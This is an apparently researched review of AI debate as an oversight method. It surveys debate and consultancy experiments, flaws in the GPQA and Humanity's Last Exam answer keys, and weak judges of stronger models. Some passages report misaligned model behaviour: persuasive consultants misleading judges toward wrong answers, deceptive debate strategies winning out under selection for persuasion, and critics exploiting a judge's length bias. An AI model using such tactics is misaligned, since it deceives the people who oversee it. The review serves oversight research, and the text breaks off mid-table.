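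Khan and colleagues varied the general ability of their model judges. GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo at every level of debating skill, and it separated good debaters from bad ones more sharply. In consultancy, a more capable judge did hardly any better. This suggests that skill at weighing arguments helps most when the judge hears both sides. Subject knowledge may work differently, because a judge who knows the subject may be able to see what is wrong with an answer without hearing the other side.

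### Why more persuasive debaters helped and more persuasive consultants did not

To make the models more persuasive, Khan and colleagues mainly used best-of-N selection. In each round, the model wrote N arguments for its assigned answer, usually 16 in the main experiments. A second model, without access to the story, evaluated each argument next to a dummy reply stating only that the other answer was better. The argument that led this model to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer went into the transcript. The selection used no answer key, so it favored convincing arguments whether or not they were true.

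The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending the correct answer and for defending the wrong one. Almost all debaters did better with the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When two copies of the same model debate each other, this advantage determines how often the judge is right. With no advantage, accuracy would be 50%. An advantage of 200 rating points gives 76%, about what the model judge achieved.

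In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy fell with more selection. Consultants became more persuasive on both sides, but those defending wrong answers gained more. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers in earlier training, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

Some of the fall is arithmetic. If a consultant is right in 50 cases out of 100 and the judge accepts 90 of its answers, the judge can at best accept all 50 correct answers and reject 10 of the wrong ones, which makes it right 60 times. Once a judge agrees with the consultant more than half the time, any further agreement lowers the highest possible accuracy. A debate judge has to reject one side every time, so more persuasive debaters do not lower accuracy in this way.

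Some evidence suggests that human judges also benefit from better debaters. In a further test with 519 judgments, Khan and colleagues used two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and human accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models. But the weaker debaters argued about different questions. People also did about equally well with both, even though the model judges had rated Claude 2.1 much higher, so models and people are apparently persuaded by somewhat different things.

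### Later experiments on the same task

The models in this experiment are now outdated, so its comparison between human and model judges is of little use for assessing current systems. *Research Update RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy* similarly criticizes most published experiments with language-model debaters. Later work on hidden QuALITY stories is more useful for checking why debate helped than for updating the scores.

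Selecting the best of 16 arguments does not change the model. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) described a plan to train debaters on this task with reinforcement learning, but that attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had more success with a small model, Llama 3 8B, which it trained to win debates against itself and tested on 433 questions. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it from agreeing too readily.

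Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training the consultants made them more convincing but left accuracy about the same. Khan and colleagues had seen persuasive consultants reduce accuracy, but this did not happen with a less gullible judge.

The same experiment also separated the possible reasons for debate's advantage:

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
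|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, read side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who could answer each other | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows come from giving the judge a case for each answer to compare. The chance to reply adds at most two, and the judge was just as accurate after a single round, when the debaters could not respond to each other. On these questions, debate seems to work more because somebody quotes the evidence for each side than through refutation, the mechanism Irving, Christiano and Amodei had expected. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* draws a similar conclusion from the fact that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage.

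Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the models as they were and changed their instructions. They started with 35 debating strategies, kept the ones that won most often, and had a model write variations on them for 20 generations. In one test with the smallest of three Qwen 2.5 models, strategies with higher ratings led to more accurate judgments (a correlation of 0.89). That test used only ten questions, and including some strategies that the researchers had deliberately kept bad probably strengthened the correlation. Strategies chosen for winning usually carried over to new questions better than strategies chosen for helping the judge find the truth.

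However, in one of Reedi and colleagues' runs, deceptive strategies overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations, and they advise against selecting for persuasion alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a cruder problem when training models to debate mathematics. Without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge, also a model, favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Khan and colleagues had found the same preference for length in GPT-4-Turbo, so their finding that more persuasive debaters help judges find the truth may depend on the word limits they set.

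## How often expert validators disagree or err on hard science questions

The QuALITY experiments hid a story from the judges so that their own knowledge would not affect the result. Testing whether knowledge of a subject helps a judge requires questions that specialists can answer and other people cannot, even with web search. GPQA aims to provide such questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Non-specialists did find them very hard, but the specialists who checked the questions often disagreed with the people who wrote them.

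### Writing and checking GPQA

An expert took about half an hour to write each question, with one answer marked correct and three marked wrong. A validator from the same field then spent about 15 minutes trying to answer it and commented on it. The writer could revise the question in response, and a second validator from the field tried the new version. The process allowed only one revision, so any fault the second validator noticed stayed in the question.

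Three non-experts, who had trained in other fields, also tried to answer each question using the web. Large bonuses for correct answers led them to spend an average of more than 35 minutes per question. Experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and the whole dataset cost about $120,000, which limited how thoroughly each question could be checked.

The expert validators chose the marked answer 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the questions to test ways of spotting a model's false statements. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the outsiders scored about nine points above chance after searching.

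Each validator worked alone, with nobody arguing for an answer, so the 31-point gap is a baseline for knowledge and not a result about debate or consultancy. Validators from outside the field had to find an answer themselves, while a judge only has to weigh answers that others defend. Judging may be easier if bad arguments are easy to spot, or harder if a consultant speaks persuasively about a reaction the judge has never heard of.

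If each person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, the experts would know about 53% of the answers (53% plus a quarter of the remaining 47% makes 65%) and the outsiders 12%. In an experiment with two options, this gives a rough baseline of 77% for the experts and 56% for the outsiders. The real figures would probably be lower, because experimenters tend to pair the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one.

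### From 65% to 74%

The expert validators' answers to GPQA questions differed from the answer key 35% of the time. GPQA's creators read all the validators' responses and found that in a quarter of these cases, the validator admitted a mistake or described how they had made one. Counting those cases as agreement with the key raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74%.

Out of 1,000 expert answers, 650 matched the key, about 88 differed because of a mistake the expert later admitted, and about 262 differed for some other reason. GPQA's 74% score discounts those admitted mistakes and does not depend on removing bad questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* wrongly describes it as the score after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed.

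The remaining 26% has at least three causes. Some validators made mistakes they never noticed or admitted, which is likely when a validator has 15 minutes and two people in the same field may know different things. Some questions were ambiguous, so two well-informed people could read them differently. For other questions, the answer key was wrong.

These causes affect an experiment with judges differently. A validator's slip does no harm, because the question is still good. An ambiguous question adds noise, since a judge who understands it perfectly may still choose an answer the writer did not intend. A wrong key is worse, because a judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on how many disagreements the questions could have caused, and wrong keys could account for only a small share of them.

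### A flawed question with a usable answer

These causes can overlap, as they did in a quantum computing question that drew public criticism. The question concerns a depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise that replaces a quantum state, with some probability, with a completely random one. Physicists describe a channel with a set of matrices called Kraus operators. The question writer referred to the Kraus operators of the state, but only channels have them. One of GPQA's creators later acknowledged that the question also contained a wrong coefficient.

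The first expert validator admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the marked answer and liked the question, but noted that a solver could skip the calculation by eliminating options that failed certain mathematical conditions. The second validator spotted the misuse of the term and suggested better wording, but the only round of revision was already over. After the dataset came out, a physicist told its creators that the marked answer could still be identified as correct because it was linear in the state, as required, and satisfied completeness, the condition that keeps the total probability at one.

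The question contained a faulty statement and a validator made a mistake, but the answer key was still correct. An expert's agreement with the key is weak evidence that a question is sound, because someone working by elimination can reach the marked answer without relying on a faulty part or even noticing it. Two experts can also choose the same answer for different reasons, one of which is wrong.

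The flaw could matter more in a debate, where the debater defending the wrong answer could truthfully object that states have no Kraus operators. A lay judge might not follow the objection, but a physicist would know it was correct and might give it too much weight.

### Choosing the Diamond subset

The main version of GPQA has 448 questions. Most tests of AI models use a subset of 198, called Diamond, for which expert support for the marked answers is strongest. A question qualified if two expert validators chose the marked answer, or if one chose it and another made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

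LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark results, gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. It would be 100% if both experts had to be right, as many descriptions say, leaving out the second route. At least one expert chose the marked answer on every question. If both experts count equally, an average of 81.3% therefore means that on about 37% of the questions, or 74 of the 198, one of the two chose a different answer. For those questions, the case for the marked answer rests partly on an expert who first chose something else.

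How well agreement filters out wrong answer keys depends on why experts agree. Suppose that 10% of keys are wrong, and that an expert matches a right key 70% of the time and a wrong key only by chance, 25% of the time. Experts would then agree with the key on 65.5% of questions, close to the real figure. Two validators working independently would both match 49% of the right keys but only 6% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the questions on which both matched would cut the share of wrong keys from 10% to 1.4%.

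Now suppose the wrong keys come from misconceptions common in the field, and experts match them 70% of the time as well. The same filter would leave the share of wrong keys at 10%, because agreement among experts removes individual mistakes but not the ones they share.

The condition about outsiders works slightly against the first condition. If a question's answer key is wrong, an outsider who finds the true answer is counted as having failed, which makes the question more likely to enter Diamond. The effect is probably modest, because the outsiders also failed most of the sound questions.

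One of GPQA's creators estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have a single objectively correct answer. He guessed that the share was near the top of that range, but he had no measurement of how often experts agree for the wrong reasons. He could think of only one way to find out, which was to have writers and validators discuss each question together.

### Models now outscore the validators

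LabIndex also reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of Diamond questions, or about 16 of the 198, may be invalid. Epoch concluded that at least 90% of the set is valid. This is towards the favourable end of the creator's range.

The best models already score above the level at which such faults should begin to limit their scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% as of September 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. Epoch AI also calls GPQA clearly saturated.

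| Who answered | Questions | Share matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders with the web | All collected | 34% |
| Expert validators | All collected | 65% |
| Expert validators, admitted mistakes discounted | All collected | 74% |
| Expert validators | Diamond | 81.3% |
| GPT-4, when GPQA came out | Diamond | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Diamond | 95.45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diamond | 96.3% |

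Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on Diamond, but that figure is for the full set of questions before any filtering. The models therefore appear to lead by 31 points, when their lead over the validators' actual Diamond score of 81.3% is 15 points. That score is itself inflated, because a question entered Diamond only if at least one validator's answer had matched the answer key. A new group of experts would probably score lower.

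If 8% of the questions were invalid, a model that guessed on those and answered the rest correctly would score 94%. GPT-6 Astra scored about two points more, a difference of four or five questions. Epoch may have overestimated the number of invalid questions, or many of them may still lead to the marked answer, as the quantum question does. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training. GPQA's creators expected that once scores passed the level of expert agreement, further gains would increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

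When GPQA came out, a domain expert usually knew more about a question in their field than the model did. Given these scores, a chemist judging a debate between current models on a Diamond question would often know less about the answer than either debater.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached top scores on GPQA, researchers turned to harder questions, whose answers are even harder to check. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, made by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Contributors could submit only questions that leading models had failed to answer. Expert reviewers then checked the submissions, but did not have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes.

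Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key and that models can solve 70% of the other 950. The models fail 285 of the sound questions. They appear to fail nearly all of the 50 faulty ones too, because their answers, right or wrong, rarely match the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% of the drafts to about 15% of the questions that remain.

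Phan and colleagues ran their own audits and found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions while testing an agent on them. It reviewed the questions in 2025 and arrived at a higher figure, which The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan and colleagues responded with a further check of biology, chemistry and health questions.

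The largest audit, by the Chinese company Alibaba, was *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined every question, its answer and the accompanying solution.

| Audit | Questions | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues, first estimate | Two audits of 300 questions | Experts checked the answers | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | People and AI tools compared answers with published research | About 29% wrong or misleading |
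| Phan and colleagues, reply | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts reviewed the answers | Experts disagreed with 18%, or 25% with a single reviewer |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Outside experts and AI models checked each item, and in-house experts decided | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |

The results differ partly because the auditors counted different things. FutureHouse looked for answers that conflict with published research. Such a conflict is strong evidence that the answer key is wrong, but a question writer may know of newer work, and published papers can be wrong too. Even simple facts can take checking. In an online discussion of the review, one reader objected to a question about what snakeflies eat, saying that nobody had ever found a snakefly in New Zealand. Another replied, citing an encyclopaedia of insects, that people had introduced them there about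 a century ago but they had not become established.

The rate of disagreement also depends on the number of reviewers. In the reply by Phan and colleagues, using more than one reviewer lowered the rate from 25% to 18%, so more than a quarter of the single reviewers' objections did not hold up. Similarly, validators admitted a mistake in a quarter of the GPQA disagreements. The two procedures differ and the match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that treating every expert objection as an error in the answer key overcounts the errors.

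Zhai and colleagues approved only 27% of the questions without changes, which sounds much worse than the other audits partly because they also repaired questions whose only fault was in the written solution. Such faults do not affect anyone's score. Their results for AI models give an idea of how many repairs did affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the text-only questions where they changed the problem or the answer, and from 33% to 43% on all the text-only questions. The second rise is about 26% of the first, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives the same figure for most of the other models they tested.

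Even 26% is an upper estimate of wrong answer keys among the repaired questions, because it includes questions where only the notation or wording needed correcting. The unresolved questions could contain more wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models' answers to help find suspect keys. People made the final decisions, but if the models' answers influenced them, some of the rise in the models' scores comes from this method.

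The problems with the questions differed by field. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had an answer the reviewers judged incorrect. In physics, the reviewers could neither confirm nor reject most of the answers, often because the question depended on unstated assumptions. An experimenter who used the original questions would therefore risk having wrong answer keys in biology and medicine and uncertain ones in physics.

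One of the repairs shows how small the difference between the two can be. The question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the second model would accept if it were identical to the first. The original answer was less than all of it, because the two steps use different routines on a graphics chip and produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to all of it, which is correct in theory. An engineer could fairly defend the original answer as a description of real hardware, and fault the question for not specifying whether it meant theory or practice.

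The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have continued to correct it. Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported serious errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the makers cleaned the refined version, HLE-Diamond, with help from research communities, and it has 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Estimating how many errors remain would require experts who had no part in the cleaning. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) offers an easier way to decide which questions such experts should check first. Its statistical method flags suspicious questions, and in nine benchmarks up to 84% of the flagged questions proved to be faulty. Because that figure covers only flagged questions, it is not an error rate for a whole benchmark.

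Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5, which newer models have since succeeded, a score of 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions of the original exam. At that score, disputed answer keys account for a large part of a model's apparent errors. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and the model never matched a wrong one, more than a third of its apparent errors would come from the keys.

### What a wrong key does to a comparison of judges

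In an experiment with two answers, a wrong key also gives judges credit for picking the false one. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key and *a* the judge's true accuracy. The accuracy that the experimenter measures is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

The first term covers correct verdicts on questions whose answer key is right, and the second covers mistaken verdicts that happen to match a wrong key. Subtracting the lay judges' score from the experts' cancels the separate *e*, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*.

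If experts are right 90% of the time and lay judges 60% of the time, an answer key that is wrong on 10% of questions lowers the experts' measured accuracy to 82% and the lay judges' to 58%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. The last column in the table below shows how many more judgments an experiment would need to detect the gap as reliably as with a perfect key.

| Wrong keys | Experts' measured accuracy | Lay judges' measured accuracy | Measured gap | Judgments needed |
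|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 1× |
| 5% | 86% | 59% | 27 points | 1.4× |
| 10% | 82% | 58% | 24 points | 1.9× |
| 18% | 75.6% | 56.4% | 19.2 points | 3.2× |
| 29% | 66.8% | 54.2% | 12.6 points | 8.1× |

The last two rows use the biology and chemistry figures from Humanity's Last Exam and assume that every disputed answer in the key is wrong, so they are close to the worst case.

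Wrong answer keys distort measured accuracy less when questions have four options. If the key is wrong, a person who also misses the true answer matches the key only about a third of the time, so the gap between experts and outsiders is multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, where *e* is the share of wrong keys. These errors mostly lower the experts' measured accuracy. If 10% of GPQA's keys were wrong, the experts' 65% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 71%, and the outsiders' 34% to about 35%.

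One of GPQA's creators argues that mistakes in a benchmark mainly make the top of its score range unusable, since researchers can still compare models that score below that range. That is reasonable for ranking models, but when researchers measure how much subject knowledge helps a judge, mistakes shrink every difference proportionally, including those well below the top.

Discrimination shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*, and the wrong-side acceptance rate can change substantially. Suppose an expert accepts 90% of truly correct answers and 10% of truly wrong ones. If 10% of keys are wrong, a tenth of the consultants supposedly defending a wrong answer are defending the correct one, and the expert accepts 90% of those. The measured wrong-side acceptance rate is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%, and half of these acceptances would be correct verdicts.

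Wrong answer keys can also make well-calibrated judges look overconfident. If 7.5% of the keys were wrong, as the 92.5% ceiling on QuALITY would imply, a judge who was rightly 95% sure would be marked right 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that same rate among judges who were at least 95% sure, so some of the judges' apparent overconfidence may have come from wrong keys.

These calculations assume that a judge is as likely to find the true answer when the key is wrong as when it is right. The assumption would fail if a question writer fell for a misconception that lay people share. If lay judges found the true answer to only 20% of the questions with a wrong key, their measured score in the example with 10% of keys wrong would be 62%, and the experts' measured lead would be 20 points instead of 24. If the misconception were instead common among specialists, the experts would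 match the wrong key more often, and their measured lead could be larger than the formula predicts.

The formula also holds only if the other option is correct whenever the key is wrong. An experimenter who reduces a GPQA question to two options may discard the true answer, and some questions have no correct answer. If judges choose at random on such questions, experts and lay judges alike score 50% on them. If 10% of questions were like this, the experts would appear to score 86% and the lay judges 59%, a gap of 27 points.

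Using Diamond reduces the problem of wrong answer keys but introduces a selection bias. Diamond consists of questions that experts answered correctly and outsiders missed, so an experiment comparing the two groups would find a larger gap on it than on the full set of questions first written. The selection also favours topics on which specialists agree, so it may underrepresent the disputed topics that judges find hardest.

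If further specialists review the answer key, they would need to check every question, or a random sample, without knowing which answers the judges chose. Reviewing only the questions where an expert judge disagreed with the key would bias the comparison between expert and lay judges, because it would correct the experts' scores without checking whether lay judges had gained credit for matching wrong answers in the key.

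## Debates on technical questions when no text is hidden from the judge

A lay person judging a debate about a GPQA question can read the same question and answers as the debaters and still be unable to tell whether an argument is sound. A program could check the quotations from the QuALITY stories, but no program can confirm a debater's claim about how two chemicals react.

Programming questions have the same problem. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of two small pilots at New York University, points out that a dishonest adviser could in principle invent consistent rules for a programming language. A judge who cannot program would have no grounds to object. Those pilots used human judges, but the larger experiments on technical questions used language models, with a weaker model standing in for the less knowledgeable human judge.

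### Weaker models as judges in 2024

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first large experiment of this kind, using only models as judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now long outdated, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a wrong one picked at random. On five of the datasets, which they call closed tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were GPQA, school and college exam questions, primary-school mathematics, artificial logic problems, and questions that invite popular misconceptions.

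In the version of GPQA with a hidden text, the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer. This made the questions much easier, since the debater on the wrong side had to find support in a text explaining why the other side was right.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on both the closed tasks and those with a hidden text. When Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a judge answering alone, the results differed between the two kinds of task. With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, and all the judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On the closed tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemma was probably too weak to learn from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro already knew as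 much as the debaters.

These comparisons pool datasets of the same type. A judge's accuracy on the 128 GPQA questions alone has a margin of error of about eight points, which is too wide to reveal a small benefit. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the New York researchers described the GPQA and exam-question results as not positive for debate.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about the artificial logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. On QuALITY, by contrast, the honest debater had often failed to produce the decisive evidence. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering did not help, and sometimes made them less accurate.

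For open consultancy, the researchers kept only the consultancies that assigned Gemini 1.5 Pro the answer it would have chosen itself. On the closed tasks, that answer was correct 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84%. But the judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so their discrimination was close to zero. When the model had to defend its choice against an opponent, the judges rejected its wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected a few more of the right ones.

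Judges also caught wrong answers less often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well judges would catch a model's real mistakes.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Two years later, Elasky and Nakasako first got mostly negative results on coding and reasoning tasks, again with models as judges. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and showing the judge the debaters' answers without their arguments worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

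The same two researchers and Naman Goyal then changed the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer and explains why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. They compare this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic.

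The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule behind a set of grids. Test cases and hidden solutions determined which answers were right, so the results did not depend on experts agreeing. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added olympiad mathematics.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. If 60.8% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378. Julian Michael, who had led the New York experiment on QuALITY, objected that macro-F1 can favour debate merely because debate leads judges to accept and reject more evenly. Elasky and colleagues responded with other measures, including Youden's J, which is the same as discrimination. The last column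 of this table is twice the change they reported in balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones.

| Debater and judge (all models) | Task | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, open consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Change in discrimination, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.28 |
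| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +0.12 |
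| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +0.05 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the third row, 73.7% of the proposer's programs were correct, and the judge accepted 86.4% of all programs after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. Combined with the macro-F1 scores, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 95% of the correct programs either way, but accepted about 62% of the incorrect ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. With a simpler judge prompt, however, debate's lead in macro-F1 on these problems shrank from 14 points to 7, because consultancy improved.

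On mathematics, debate did better than consultancy partly because consultancy hurt the judges' performance. All three judges did worse after hearing the proposer defend its answer than after seeing the answer alone. With debate, gpt-oss did only as well as it did with no arguments, and Qwen3-4B did worse than it did with none. A lay person deciding whether to trust a model's solution might also be better off not asking the model to justify it, although nobody tested that here.

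Michael also objected that this format is not really debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and nobody has to defend a false claim. He called it a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The results give some evidence on whether an honest second opinion helps a weaker judge, but less on how that judge would cope with an adviser trying to mislead it.

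### Checking a critique or taking it on trust

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for a critic to be useful. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does when the judge sees only the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's objection as a claim to check rather than testimony to summarize.

Every strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this did not predict which judges would benefit from debate. In the code and puzzle experiments, the critic clearly outperformed the judge in the three pairings where debate helped. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than one point. Rebuttals added nothing in the pairings where debate helped, and judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict 94%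 to 99% of the time.

The researchers assessed the second condition by reviewing transcripts and recording whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, judges did so in 88% to 100% of the cases reviewed, after both full consultancies and full debates. The gpt-oss judge and the smaller Qwen judge did less of their own work once a critic had given an opinion. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

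An earlier version of the post by Elasky and colleagues describes one case of each kind. In the first, a program had to construct a tree, a set of points branching out from a root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a requested total. Each point has a subtree, which consists of that point and everything below it. The program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, but the minimum is higher. With three points, the smallest possible total is five (3 + 1 + 1), from a root with two branches. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic suggested testing three points with a total of three, which is impossible. The judge then derived the minimum for itself, traced the program on that input, and rejected the program.

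In the second case, a program worked for every input except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, though the program had no such rule, and then confidently dismissed the objection. Someone who read only the judge's explanation might well have thought the judge had checked the program.

A lay person who can't follow code could confirm that 3 + 1 + 1 makes five, but not whether the program would accept a total of three. A critic can reduce how much a judge needs to know, but the judge may still need some subject knowledge to tell whether the objection applies to the answer.

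There are also reasons to doubt that the successful judges were really checking. The reviewed rates cover only correct verdicts, so they leave out cases in which a judge checked a false objection and wrongly upheld it. Elasky and colleagues later reported three judges' results separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that much of the benefit probably came from judges rubber-stamping a better-informed critic. Critics tend to be wrong on the hardest questions, which explains some of the drop, but a judge that could really check would probably lose less.

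### When two advisers disagree

Jiang and colleagues used models as judges on harder science questions. They asked pairs of strong models to answer questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 cases in which the two disagreed and one was right. At least at the start, each model argued for the answer it had given rather than an assigned one.

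The study compared debate with a procedure called disagreement resolution, in which the two models look for the specific point on which they differ and either may adopt the other's answer after each exchange. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The last column of the table shows the score of a judge who always backed the stronger of the two advisers.

| Questions and advisers | Judge (model) | Judge alone | Two separate advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always backing the stronger adviser |
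|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% | 60.3% |
| GPQA, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 60.3% |
| GPQA, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 65.4% |
| GPQA, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 45.2% | 46.8% | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| Average over all three datasets | Both | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

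Averaged over all questions, debate was no better than picking one of the two advisers at random. On GPQA, it was about as good as reading two separate arguments. The scores differed by two or three points, which means little with 101 or 126 questions. Disagreement resolution did better in most conditions, but its overall average was below the score from always trusting the stronger adviser.

The procedure also left the judge with almost nothing to do. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that dishonest ones would undermine the procedure. It is useful for settling disputes between experts before a lay person sees them, but it does not show whether the lay person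 can judge.

Disagreement resolution lost its advantage with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate. The GPQA results also show that judges who know equally little about a question can differ in how well they judge a debate about it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma both did about as well as guessing when they answered alone, but after a debate GPT-4o-mini was right 64% to 69% of the time and Gemma only 47% to 50%.

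### Five people who could not program

The pilots in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* are much smaller, but their judges actually lacked the relevant training. The researchers recruited five non-programmers who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the program would produce. They could question the AI advisers and search the web. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, covering the same four questions.

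The first pilot used easy programs, with GPT-4 Turbo as the adviser. The second used interview-level programs and Claude 3 Opus.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
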